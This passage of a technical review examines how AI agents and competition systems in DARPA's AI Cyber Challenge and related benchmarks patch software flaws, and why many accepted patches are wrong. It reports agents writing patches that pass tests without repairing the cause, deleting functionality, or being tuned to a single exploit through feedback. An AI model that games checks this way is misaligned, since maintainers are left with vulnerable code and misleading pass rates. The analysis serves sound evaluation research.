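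The experiment was more lenient than the final in one respect, because it replayed only the organisers' inputs. The final also used inputs from all seven teams, which might have exposed some of the incomplete repairs. But extra crashing inputs can't show that a patch has changed how the program handles ordinary data.

### What was wrong with the patches

Zhang and colleagues sort the mistakes into five types, and the agents' patches for a single flaw could show several of them.

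Some patches treated the symptom but not the cause. Several flaws in PDFBox and POI made the program loop forever on a specially crafted document. A common repair was to limit the number of iterations. The program then finishes in time, so the patch passes, but the mistake that caused the endless loop remains. The program might also stop partway through a large, legitimate document that needs more iterations than the limit allows. Zhang and colleagues name four flaws for which the agents made this error. Neither agent nor any competing system produced a valid patch for any of the four.

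Other patches were incomplete. The systemd double free that crashed only on the second run came from a function that freed memory but left its caller holding the old address. One patch cleared the address in the caller where the crash had occurred. This stopped the crash but left the function unfixed, so other callers could still free the same memory twice. libexif had a similar case.

A patch for PDFBox made its XML reader more secure but left out a critical security setting. XML is a text format for structured data, and an XML file can make the program that reads it fetch another file or contact a web address. An attacker can use this to reach private data unless the programmer configures the reader securely.

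The crash reports for Mongoose, a networking library, were misleading. The project's source is available both as separate files and as one large combined file. Markers in the combined file made the sanitizer list the separate files in its reports, so the agents repaired those and missed the combined one.

The longest list of examples covers ten flaws whose patches removed the crash but changed what the program did. One was in libavif, a library that reads and writes images in the AVIF format, which can store brightness separately from colour. The library works out each pixel's colour partly from the pixels next to it. The patch mishandled those neighbouring pixels, so colours at the edges came out wrong. The image still opened without a crash, so only a test that compared the colours would have detected the error.

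A patch for Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, changed symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside an archive often gives a relative location, such as "the file next to this one". The patch was supposed to check that the link stayed inside the destination folder, but it also rewrote the link as a full path from the top of the disk. If a user later moved the folder, the link would still point to the old location.

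A few patches added new bugs. In shadowsocks-libev, an extra "break" statement made part of the encoding code unreachable. One patch for the systemd double free deleted a call that released memory, so the program could no longer free that memory twice but leaked it instead. DARPA had used a more extreme version of this patch, which deletes every call to free, to illustrate a "Superman defense".

Finally, some repairs required knowledge that the agents lacked. A network packet often includes its length, but the sender can write any number there. Wireshark also keeps lengths that it has verified. Patches for one Wireshark flaw confused the two and relied on a number that an attacker controls. Another Wireshark flaw involved a protocol for industrial cameras. Devices that use this protocol keep certain information at addresses set by a published standard, and a correct patch depended on knowing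 how Wireshark manages those addresses.

Zhang and colleagues credit the competing systems with repairing 16 flaws that the two agents could not, including the systemd double free, and conclude that these systems made fewer mistakes of this kind. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reviewers read the two agents' patches, while the results for the competing systems come from the competition's records. Some of the 16 repairs could have faults that the scorer didn't detect.

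### How many patches the scorer accepted

The competition's records include each team's patch accuracy. The number of accepted patches below is calculated from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Team | Counted patches | Accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
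| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

In total, the scorer accepted 99 of 202 patches (49%). The systems were much better at proving flaws, with 203 of 241 counted PoVs (84%) accepted.

These percentages do not measure how often a patch was correct, and they are not comparable with the results of the manual review, partly because surplus patches counted as inaccurate. If a system had submitted three slightly different, correct versions of the bounds check for the example parser, the scorer would have credited one and counted the other two as inaccurate, for an accuracy of 33%.

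Other rules made the figures too high. Failing the functional tests did not affect accuracy, so the blanket refusal would not have lowered a team's percentage. A patch that passed every test but distorted an image's colours would also have counted as accurate.

Surplus patches probably explain part of the gap between the teams. Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse have the three lowest percentages, and only their systems did not work out a smallest set of patches before submitting. These systems could also submit patches without a PoV, which is riskier, and the percentages don't show how much each cause contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's and FuzzingBrain's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

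Shellphish's perfect score is based on only 11 patches. If the scorer accepted 76% of a system's patches on average, the system would still have about a 5% chance of getting 11 accepted in a row (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to strict filtering before submission and to which flaws the system happened to patch. The figures for 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse are even less informative, because a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission system blocked most of its patches and Lacrosse's system crashed.

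The teams' declarations of which patches, PoVs and SARIF reports belonged to the same flaw are further evidence that patches were the weak point. Eight of the 99 declarations were wrong, seven because the patch did not work and only one because the system had matched items that did not belong together.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers knew about patches that pass tests without repairing anything long before the AI Cyber Challenge. GenProg, an influential repair system from around 2010, made random changes to a program and kept a version that passed the tests. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) quotes GenProg's definition of a repair, which counts a program as repaired if it passes every test of existing behaviour and at least one test that the bug had caused to fail.

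In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. They called a patch **plausible** if the program gave the right output on every test, and **correct** if it repaired the bug. Most of the reported patches were not even plausible. The systems had accepted them because of mistakes in the software that ran the tests. Some test scripts checked only that the program finished normally, not that its output was right.

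Almost all of the patches were incorrect, and most only removed functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems. A search that rewards passing tests often finds a deletion first, because deleting code is an easy way to stop it from misbehaving.

Language models propose more sensible changes than GenProg did, but a system that accepts any patch that passes its tests has the same weakness. In the 2025 experiment, reviewers checked which plausible patches were correct. Most recent benchmarks skip that step because it is slow, so they report the number of plausible patches.

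### Benchmarks that test with one exploit and the project's own tests

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, collected 1,000 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go from the public CVE catalogue of known flaws. To test patches, they needed a working exploit for each flaw, and they allowed two hours per flaw to get one running. They succeeded for 192 of the 442 flaws with a public exploit and wrote exploits for 38 of the rest. The resulting 230 flaws probably overrepresent those that are easy to reproduce. Each exploit had to work before the official patch and fail after it. To check that the software still worked, they looked for tests in each project that exercised the code near the patch.

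In the main experiment, ten language models and three agents each received the vulnerable function and had one attempt to repair it. SWE-Agent, a program-repair agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best, repairing 53 of the 230 flaws (23%).

Another eight of its patches stopped the exploit but failed the project's tests. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, from 53 patches that stopped the exploit to 41 that also passed the tests. Across all 13 models and agents, 638 patches stopped the exploit, and 81 of these, about one in eight, broke something the tests covered.

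The true share is probably higher. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which tests a repair system on the same benchmark, counts only 176 flaws with both an exploit and project tests. The other 54 apparently had no test that could have shown that a patch broke the program.

*ExploreRepair* also shows how much the reported numbers depend on definitions. It calls a patch plausible if it stops the exploit and successful if it also passes the project's tests. For N flaws, P plausible patches and S successful ones, its overfitting rate is

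(P − S) / N

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives (53 − 41) / 230, or about 5%. But the chance that a patch that stops the exploit has also broken the program is (53 − 41) / 53, or about 23%. Dividing by all the flaws makes the problem look small whenever a system repairs few of them. The formula also misses patches like the length-40 filter, which pass the project's tests but fail against a different attack.

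For flaws in C and C++, *ExploreRepair* uses another benchmark, which has no functional tests, so a patch only has to stop the exploit to succeed. The researchers removed five of the original 40 flaws, leaving 35, because the unpatched program already passed the exploit test. A patch that did nothing would have counted as a repair for those five.

Wei and colleagues found that models did much better when they could see why a patch had failed and try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs rose from 52 to 122 with up to five rounds of feedback, and to 134 with ten. Feedback helps to correct the simple faults in many first attempts, such as a mismatched quotation mark that stopped the program from running. But the feedback also included failed exploit tests, so the models could keep adjusting a patch to fit the particular exploit. DARPA's final prevented this by replaying the crashing inputs only after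 the deadline.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may pass all the tests without fixing the flaw. They read the tests to make sure these reached the vulnerable code, which is a more limited check than reading the patches. On average, the models and agents repaired 32.5% of the flaws whose official patch changed one to five lines, but only 7.7% of the harder flaws, whose official patch changed more than 20.

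### Judging a patch only by whether the attack fails

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulnRepairEval*, argue that passing a project's tests doesn't show that an attacker can no longer get in. In their benchmark, a repair counts as successful if the original exploit no longer works on the patched program. They started with 448 Python vulnerabilities, found runnable exploit code for 109 and kept 23. The benchmark runs each exploit in two environments that differ only in the patch, so that only the patch can explain a difference in the results.

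Twelve models received the vulnerable file but were not told where in it the flaw was. The best model repaired five of the 23 flaws, and the average was about 7%. The most common failure was identifying the wrong code as the problem, which usually happened in 60% to 78% of a model's attempts. Telling the models what type of flaw to look for helped only a little.

Even the five successes may include bad patches. Since the benchmark doesn't require patches to pass functional tests, it would accept the blanket refusal for the example parser, and also the length-40 filter if the exploit sent forty As. Wang and colleagues meant their criterion to be stricter than running a project's tests, and it is stricter about security, but it allows a patch to break the program.

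*P2Patch* (2026) describes a more demanding test. After a patch blocks the original exploit, the system attacks the patched program to find another way to trigger the same flaw. The length-40 filter would fail as soon as the system tried a 41-letter name. Whenever a new attack works, all later versions of the patch must block it too. The final version must also behave like the original program in a set of comparison tests.

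### Repairing flaws that do not crash

Liu and colleagues tested newer models on broken access control, where a program lets users see or change things they should not, as when a shop shows a customer a stranger's invoice. They assembled 46 such flaws from six real web applications, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the file-sharing service Nextcloud.

They define the problem by comparing what an application should do with what it does. Let q be a request that someone could send, such as "show invoice 1002". The intended policy either allows or denies it, and so does the program. There are two kinds of mistake:

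under-restriction = {q : the policy denies q but the program allows it}

over-restriction = {q : the policy allows q but the program denies it}

The reported flaw consists of requests in the under-restriction set. A good patch must deny all of them and add nothing to the over-restriction set. In the shop, the patch must stop strangers from reading invoice 1002 but still let the customer who owns it read it.

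Since nothing crashes, Liu and colleagues detected unauthorised reading by placing a long random marker in the victim's data, like the secret code in the shop's invoice. For attacks that change data, they checked the database for the change. They also wrote a functional test for each flaw, in which a user with the right permission tried the same action. The projects' own tests were not enough on their own because they rarely cover the particular page and type of user involved.

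Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 79% of the flaws on average over three runs, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, repaired 77%. Both could read the whole application. Eight models averaged 38% when they had to write a patch in a single reply and were given only the files that the official patch had changed. More than a third of their patches had formatting errors and could not be applied to the code. When the models received those error messages and could request more files, their average rose to 66%.

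These results are far better than the 23% on Wei and colleagues' benchmark, but they don't show how much the models improved in a year, because the flaws were different and the newer models received a written description of how to exploit each one. Liu and colleagues cut off internet access during the tests, but all of the models came out after the official patches, so some of those patches may have been in their training data.

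Over all the models and conditions, 2,735 patches could be applied and built. The two tests divided them as follows:

| | Functional test passed | Functional test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit blocked | 1,925 | 169 |
| Exploit still worked | 588 | 53 |

Each test catches bad patches that the other misses. A referee using only the functional test would have accepted 2,513 patches, including 588 (23%) that left the flaw open. A referee using only the exploit, as in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, would have accepted 2,094, including 169 (8%) that blocked legitimate users. The models' patches left the flaw open more than three times as often as they blocked legitimate users.

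Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of the 810 failures, and three doctoral students checked a sample of 108. In that sample, 96% of the model's labels matched the students' majority view. Most failed patches were in a sensible place but enforced the wrong rule, or enforced the right rule in a way that did not work. Among patches that passed the functional test but left the exploit working, 46% had also missed part of the problem, for example by protecting the page that shows a record but not the one that deletes it.

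One patch for XWiki, a program for building shared websites, was supposed to stop users from re-enabling accounts that an administrator had disabled. Kimi K2.7-Code, the model that wrote the patch, added a check of a property called "disabled", which does not exist in XWiki. XWiki instead uses a property called "active", which is zero for a disabled account. The new check looked reasonable but never took effect. The model had not received the file that defines "active".

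The 1,925 patches that passed both tests are plausible but not confirmed to be correct. Each was tested with an exploit and a functional test written for that flaw, and by convention Liu and colleagues counted these patches as free of mistakes. Experts might have rejected some of them in a review like the one in the 2025 experiment.

### Official patches with the same mistakes

People also write patches that pass tests but are wrong. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests on the 46 official patches, five failed. Three patches for the note-taking program Usememos left the exploit working, and one of these also broke a legitimate function. The other two, for OpenEMR, blocked the attack but also denied access to some users who should have had it.

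One of the OpenEMR flaws let patients open other patients' appointments by changing the appointment number in the request. The official patch searched for that number in a list of the patient's own appointments and refused the request if it was not there. The search function returned the number's position in the list, counting from zero. If the appointment was first in the list, the function returned 0, which the patch treated as "not found". The patch stopped the attack but could prevent patients from opening the first appointment in their own list. OpenEMR released it in August 2022 and corrected it almost two years later. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a patch that avoided the problem by looking up the appointment's owner in the database.

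Wang and colleagues list three incomplete repairs in widely used Python software that later needed their own CVEs. One was in PyYAML, which reads configuration files. Its developers repaired a flaw that let attackers run their own code, but attackers could still do so by another route.

It is risky to judge a machine's patch by how closely it resembles the official one, because a different patch can be better. Liu and colleagues found this with a model's patch for a flaw in Apache InLong, a data-transfer system. The model's patch also closed a second access-control flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. The researchers reported the second flaw to the developers, and it now has its own CVE.

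## Further checks on patches and what they add

The 2025 experiment showed that a patch can build, stop the known crashes, pass the functional tests and still be wrong. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) or a maintainer can run more demanding tests before accepting a patch. The finalists used some of the methods below, and researchers have since measured others.

### More crashing inputs

The quickest check to add is replaying more PoVs before submitting a patch. Each replay takes little time once the program is built, but a repair may need many drafts. Zhang and colleagues report that Team Atlanta's and FuzzingBrain's systems therefore tested drafts on a single PoV and ran the others only on the finished patch.

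Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, built 429 security tests for 116 flaws in software that uses language models. They started from a known exploit and looked for other ways to trigger the same mistake, which gave them almost four tests per flaw. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the officially repaired one. Without the second condition, they might have kept a variant that triggers a different flaw, and a good patch would then fail the test. A CRS working on a new flaw has no official repair, so it can't confirm its variants this way.

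The results of the final don't show how much the extra PoVs helped. Theori's and Team Atlanta's systems both tested each patch on every PoV they had, but the scorer accepted 32% of Theori's patches and 84% of Team Atlanta's. Testing on more PoVs also can't expose a patch that damages only ordinary behaviour.

### Fuzzing the patched program

A fuzzer can search the patched program for attacks that nobody has found yet. If a patch for the example parser wrongly lets 17-letter names through, a fuzzer that varies the length byte will find the mistake almost at once.

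Shellphish's system fuzzed each patch for five minutes, which added little delay because it held patches back for at least an hour anyway. FuzzingBrain's system fuzzed only patches written without a PoV, for 25 seconds each. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the team's paper, lists three requirements for a patch. It must compile, pass the functional tests and stop any known PoVs. A patch written without a PoV meets the last requirement automatically, so the short fuzzing run was the only test that tried to crash the patched program.

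A run like this is likely to find fewer flaws in Java than in C. When Zhang and colleagues fuzzed the unpatched programs for up to six hours, they found 30 of the 40 planted C flaws but only 4 of the 23 Java flaws. Java inputs often need a complicated structure, such as valid XML, that random changes break. For most of the Java flaws, a patch that did nothing would probably have passed five minutes of fuzzing, unless the fuzzer started from a working PoV.

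A crash in the patched program may also come from an older, unrelated flaw. Meta (2025) avoided this problem in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for repairing C and C++ programs, by including only flaws whose official repair survived fuzzing without new crashes. Meta's security experts examined 44 machine-written patches that had stopped the original crash and survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and judged 39 of them wrong. The patches came from Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, working in a simple repair tool that looked only at functions named in the crash report, and better systems would make fewer mistakes.

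Shellphish's system fuzzed its patches for longer than any other finalist's, and the scorer accepted all 11 that counted. Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing this result to fuzzing alone. With only 11 patches, luck could explain much of it. Team Atlanta's system did no fuzzing of this kind, and a system with its acceptance rate would still have all 11 patches accepted about one time in seven. The two teams' rates also cover different mixes of flaws, because each includes only the flaws for which the team submitted a patch. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shellphish found 28 flaws and repaired 11, while Team Atlanta found 43 and repaired 31. If Shellphish's 11 were mostly simple cases, such as a missing length check, its rate would have been high with or without fuzzing. Its system also applied several other checks, including a language model's verdict.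 Measuring what the fuzzing added would require scoring the same candidate patches with and without it.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference in what they do. It can detect a patch that makes the program give wrong answers, which fuzzing for crashes can't do.

Meta compares the patched program with the official repair. A fuzzer supplies the inputs, and a debugger pauses both programs just after the repaired code has finished and compares their variables and return values. The tool runs each input three times so that it can ignore values that change from run to run. On the 44 patches that the experts reviewed, it gave these results:

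| | Experts judged the patch right | Experts judged the patch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No difference found | 5 | 7 |
| Difference found | 0 | 32 |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches and kept all five correct ones, so 7 of the 12 patches that passed were wrong. Five correct patches are too few to show that the comparison rarely rejects correct ones, since a test that rejected 45% of them would still keep all five about one time in twenty.

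Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, also use the official repair, but they rely on the tests that developers added with it. One of their 112 bugs is in range(), a PHP function that produces a list of numbers. It crashed when a caller passed a number and an empty array. One possible patch makes the function refuse any such mixture of types unless both values are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but the function now also refuses the number 9.9 with the text "0", a legitimate call that the developers' new test makes. Le and colleagues found that models' pass rates on such tests were low and that newer models did only slightly better.

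A new flaw has no official repair, but the flawed program itself can serve as the reference. The old range() handled 9.9 and "0" correctly, so comparing old and new on that call would also have exposed the bad patch. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, build a checker on this idea. In the notation used earlier for the original program P and the patched program P′, it looks for an input x such that

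¬bad(P, x) and P′(x) ≠ P(x)

In words, the original program handled x without crashing, but the patched version behaves differently on it. One such input proves that the patch changed ordinary behaviour, and a developer can check this by running both versions on that input. If the search finds no such input, the patch may still have changed behaviour on one that the search missed.

The main example comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The program looked up a name, got a number and used it as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. A bad patch reversed the test for a successful lookup, so the program rejected every valid name. This blanket refusal passed the project's own tests because none checked that a valid name still worked.

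Sarker and Lahiri tested the checker on 134 good patches and 251 wrong ones, all of which stopped the original crash. They made the wrong ones by altering developers' repairs, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. The checker records the values that the patched function writes to memory, ignoring addresses and the order of the writes. Its success depended heavily on where the test inputs came from:

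| Source of the inputs | Wrong patches caught | Good patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the crashing input, without a language model | 10% | 6% |
| A language model shown the flaw and the code | 46% | 16% |
| A language model's predictions of how this patch changes behaviour | 64% | 18% |
| Such predictions for all the patches, pooled | 71% | 30% |

Running the patched program on ordinary inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught just 6% of the wrong patches.

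Many of the false alarms occur because the original program is flawed and developers sometimes change more than the behaviour that crashed. In another OpenSC repair, they corrected a memory error and also made the program stop when an operation failed, where it had previously carried on. The checker flagged this good repair because the program now behaved differently on inputs that had never crashed it. Someone has to decide whether such a change is intentional.

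Applying these rates to the 53 flaws for which Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose each flaw had one patch, and 33 of the patches were right and 20 wrong. A check that caught 64% of the wrong patches and flagged 18% of the right ones would leave about 27 right and 7 wrong. The share of wrong patches would fall from 38% to 21%, but about six right patches would be rejected. The real benefit could be quite different, because an altered developer patch may be easier or harder to catch than a coding agent's mistake.

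### Proving that a patch is right

A proof can cover every input at once. In the example parser, let n be the length byte. The buffer has positions 0 to 15, and the parser writes to positions 0 to n − 1. The bounds check guarantees that n ≤ 16, so

last position written = n − 1 ≤ 15

No message can overflow the buffer. If a patch instead allows a length n of up to 17, the last position can be 16, so the proof fails and n = 17 is a counterexample. An automatic solver can find this counterexample by treating n as an unknown, without trying lengths one by one.

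The blanket refusal would also pass this proof, because it never writes to the buffer. A second proof has to show that the old and new versions agree on legitimate messages:

for every message m with n ≤ 16: P′(m) = P(m)

The condition on n is necessary because a repaired program should behave differently on an attack. Only the bounds check passes both proofs. The blanket refusal fails this second one, and the length-40 filter fails only the first.

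Proofs are much harder for larger programs because the number of possible paths through the code grows quickly with program size. Research tools such as SymDiff and UC-KLEE look for differences by treating inputs as unknowns, but the patch checks that Zhang and colleagues list for the seven finalists include no formal proofs.

A proof can also establish the wrong property. If the check were only a proof that the program always finishes, the PDFBox patches that merely limited the number of iterations would pass.

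### Asking a language model

Three of the finalists' systems used a language model to judge their patches. In Team Atlanta's system, the model checked whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. In Shellphish's and FuzzingBrain's, it checked whether a patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects, although FuzzingBrain's system ran this check only on patches written without a PoV. A model might detect that a patch limits a loop without correcting it, even if no test contains a document long enough to reveal the problem.

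A model's verdict on a patch might be wrong. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 compare patches with the official repairs. The verdicts were unreliable because the models overlooked errors that would stop a program from running and were misled by patches that merely resembled the official repair, so Wei and colleagues relied mainly on running the patched programs. Newer models may judge better, but a model that only reads code still can't observe what the program does when it runs.

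Sarker and Lahiri also tested a checker that doesn't run any code. Instead, Claude Opus 4.6 has to describe the inputs on which the two versions would behave differently, the path those inputs would take through each version, and the resulting change. When the model didn't have to follow this structure, it much more often reported differences that didn't exist. The checker caught 79% of the wrong patches, compared with 64% when a second agent turned the predictions into inputs and ran them. The 79% was measured only on wrong patches, so it doesn't show how often the checker would reject a good one.

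A model that reviews patches can catch mistakes that no test exposes, but relying on its verdict means trusting a model's reasoning, which the competitions' checks were designed to avoid. The risk is smaller if the model can only reject patches, because a patch must still pass every other check. A wrong verdict then either rejects a good patch or lets through a bad one that would have passed without the review. The risk grows if people skip their own review because the model approved the patch. A model reviewing its own patch may also repeat the misunderstanding that made the patch wrong.

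Asking the model for an input is safer. If it predicts that a patch rejects valid names, it can supply one, and anyone can run the patched and unpatched programs on that name to check the prediction. A wrong prediction then wastes only a little computing time. Deciding whether the change was intended still takes judgment.

### Human review

An expert can consider together the cause of a flaw, the purpose of the program and the likely effects of a patch. Reviewers found the wrong patches in both Meta's study and the 2025 experiment, but expert review is slow. Assuming a 40-hour week, review in the 2025 experiment took about 44 minutes per flaw, counting each agent's flaws separately, while model fees were about $3 per flaw.

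Reviewers also make mistakes. To build their benchmark, Wei and colleagues had four security researchers reduce 1,000 official repairs to the lines needed to remove the flaw. Eight senior experts then checked the results and had 103 revised, because the first team had kept or removed the wrong lines or because the repair itself was unsuitable. Having two people judge each patch independently, as in the 2025 experiment, catches some of these errors but takes more time.

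Accounts differ on how much human review the final included. Kim and colleagues write that the organisers checked every submitted patch by hand afterwards. In its guide, DARPA only reserves the right to do so, and Zhang and colleagues describe scoring based on replayed PoVs and tests. If Kim and colleagues are right, an accepted patch had passed a stricter check than the guide required.

### Combining several repair agents

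PatchIsland, the repair part of Team Atlanta's system, gives each flaw to several agents that use different methods and models. Before writing a patch, for instance, one agent looks for rules that the project's code normally follows. Four workers run in parallel, and each tries its agents in a fixed order until one produces a patch that stops the crash and passes the functional tests. The system takes the first such patch from any worker.

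PatchIsland produced passing patches for 84 of 92 planted flaws that the organisers released after the final. Its developers also ran the repair components of two rival systems. Trail of Bits' Buttercup produced them for 57 flaws and Theori's RoboDuck for 16, though those components might have done better inside their complete systems. The gain over a single good agent was small. Two of PatchIsland's agents each reached 84 when they had five attempts at every flaw, and all five agents together reached 87.

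The main benefit was reliability. During the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool didn't start, and another ran into a model provider's usage limits, but the remaining agents kept working. The component that hands out the work was still a weak point in PatchIsland. A broken file link in systemd stopped that component, and three flaws went unrepaired.

Running more agents doesn't check a patch. Suppose each attempt produces a correct patch with probability c and a wrong patch that passes the tests with probability w. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted patch is wrong is

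w / (c + w)

Suppose each attempt has a probability c = 0.3 of producing a correct patch and w = 0.1 of producing a wrong patch that passes the checks. One attempt then yields a passing patch 40% of the time, and ten attempts yield at least one over 99% of the time, but a quarter of accepted patches are wrong in either case. If no agent can patch a flaw correctly, c is zero, and further attempts only raise the chance that a wrong patch passes. Kim and colleagues saw some agents quickly produce patches that removed a function or returned early, so they placed more careful agents first.

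PatchIsland submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organisers accepted 31. The developers examined the patches themselves and found a large difference between planted and unplanned flaws:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for planted flaws | 27 | 1 |
| Patches for unplanned flaws | 4 | 10 |

The organisers introduced some of the unplanned flaws by accident while planting others, and the rest were already in the software. Kim and colleagues blame the lack of functional tests aimed at these flaws. One wrong patch caught the error raised by a faulty JSON reader and returned nothing, leaving the fault in the reader. A correct patch for an endless recursion in PDFBox matched the fix the project later adopted, except for a blank line.

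PatchIsland also used its patches to sort crashes. If an existing patch stopped a new crash, the system treated the crash as a duplicate and did no further work on it. However, a patch that hides errors could also hide the crash from a different flaw. In the final, wrong patches led the system to set aside three PoVs. The developers checked these PoVs and found that all three were duplicates.

### Three wrong patches, check by check

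Three of the wrong patches from the 2025 experiment show how the checks complement each other. The systemd patch cleared a dangling address in one caller but left the faulty function unchanged. The PDFBox patch limited an endless loop, and the libavif patch produced wrong colours at the edges of images. The human reviewers caught all three. The other entries in the table are inferences from how each patch failed.

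| Check | systemd | PDFBox | libavif |
|---|---|---|---|
| More PoVs | Yes, if one goes through another caller | No | No |
| Fuzzing | Yes, if the harness reaches another caller | No | No |
| Comparison with the original | No | Yes, with a long enough document | Yes, if it compares the colours |
| Proof that the original fault is gone | Yes | No | No |
| Proof that legitimate inputs give the same result | No | Yes | Yes |
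| Language-model judge | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fuzzing and a comparison with the original could together have caught all three patches without relying on a model's verdict. But the fuzzer would have needed a harness that reached another caller in systemd, and the comparison would have needed a PDF that exceeded the limit and an image whose edge colours the patch changed.

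## How scoring combined the two outputs, and how teams exploited it

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA scored teams by multiplying the results from checking their PoVs and patches, so a failure in one area could cancel a success in another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, it added the results, then reduced the total if too many of a team's submissions were wrong.

### The product formula of 2015

Each program in the qualifier had its own score:

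score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of the performance and functionality scores. Evaluation was 2 if the team's PoV worked on the original program and 1 if it did not. Security depended on how well the replacement binary resisted attacks:

security = 0, if the replacement stopped none of the author's PoVs

security = 1 + ½ × (reference + consensus), otherwise

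*Reference* is the share of the author's PoVs that the replacement stopped. *Consensus* is 1 if the replacement stopped every PoV that the competitors submitted, and 0 otherwise.

Price and colleagues chose a product to signal that every part of the task mattered and that excelling at one would not be enough. They give the scores of four kinds of entry with perfect availability:

| Entry | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
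|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: a sound patch and a working PoV | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defence only: a sound patch | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Offence only: a working PoV | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Do nothing: the original program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Partial repairs earned intermediate scores. Suppose the example parser's author supplied two PoVs, the forty As and a 17-letter name, and a team submitted the length-40 filter with a working PoV. The filter stops only the forty As, so reference is ½. If a rival's PoV uses a 20-letter name, consensus is 0 and security is 1.25. The entry scores 2.5, more than half of the maximum, although the patch leaves the parser vulnerable to every other excessive length.

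A good PoV could also lower a rival's score. If it succeeded against a rival's replacement that had stopped all the author's attacks, the rival's security fell from 2 to 1.5, which reduced a score of 4 to 3.

DARPA added the rule that set security to zero after publishing a draft formula for public comment. In the draft, security could not fall below 1, so an entry that returned the original program would have earned at least 1 point, or at least 2 with a working PoV. Comments closed in February 2014, and the final version, released that March, removed those points. Price and colleagues recommend testing a formula by imagining teams that do nothing, only attack or only defend, and they cite this rule as one of the changes they made as a result.

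Fake teams were a harder problem. In its FAQ, DARPA describes several ways a dishonest competitor could use them. The fake teams could submit replacement binaries with flaws that only someone with a secret key could trigger, and the dishonest team would use the key to get credit for breaking them. DARPA therefore gave a PoV the same credit however many rivals' binaries it defeated. The fake teams could also submit genuine PoVs that all contained a secret marker, and the dishonest team could then block any input containing the marker without repairing anything. So DARPA did not reward a replacement according to the number of rivals' attacks it stopped, and one honest PoV without the marker would be enough to remove the whole consensus bonus.

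### Points for doing nothing

The 2016 final kept the product and added up the scores over all programs and rounds, but two of the terms changed:

security = 2 if no rival broke into the team's copy of the program in that round, and 1 if at least one did

evaluation = 1 + (number of rivals the team broke into ÷ 6)

The new evaluation term depended on how many rivals an attack defeated. DARPA presumably considered this safe because only seven known finalists were left.

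The more important change was that the security score could no longer be zero. A machine that left a working program unpatched earned 2 points in a round if no rival broke in and 1 point if one did. A machine with a perfect patch also earned 2 points, so the patch helped only if an attack would otherwise have succeeded. Breaking into one rival raised a score of 2 to about 2.33, and breaking into all six raised it to 4.

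Patching could be worse than doing nothing, because a service earned no points during the round it was offline for the replacement. Some teams therefore delayed patching.

The published results show how well an idle machine might have done. DARPA multiplied the scores by 100 for display, so the most a machine could earn from one program in one round was 400. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 opportunities to score, for a maximum of 568,800. At least one attack succeeded somewhere in 259 of them. If each of those attacks would also have worked on an unpatched copy, a machine that did nothing would have earned

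(1,422 × 200) − (259 × 100) = 258,500

That score would have put the idle machine in third place, ahead of Mechanical Phish, which scored 254,452. The estimate is somewhat high, because an attack that failed against every patched rival might have worked on the idle machine. A technical fault left Mayhem inactive for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds. Mayhem won with 270,042 points, less than half of the maximum and about 4% more than the idle machine's estimated score.

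These figures understate what the machines achieved. The machines had found flaws in unfamiliar binaries and written working attacks, but the formula gave most of the points for keeping services running, and many of the machines' own actions interrupted those services.

### Adding up points in 2025

For the AI Cyber Challenge final, DARPA calculated a score for each task and added up the tasks:

task score = accuracy multiplier × (PoVs + patches + report verdicts + bundles)

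A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a SARIF report up to 1. When DARPA (2025) announced the rules, it said patching counted three times as much as finding a flaw.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers weighted each result by how much it would help a project's developers. A patch earned more points than a PoV because it solves the problem rather than only demonstrating it. Judging a report earned the fewest points because the organisers considered this task partly subjective.

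All three values fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers multiplied each by

τ = ½ + (time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

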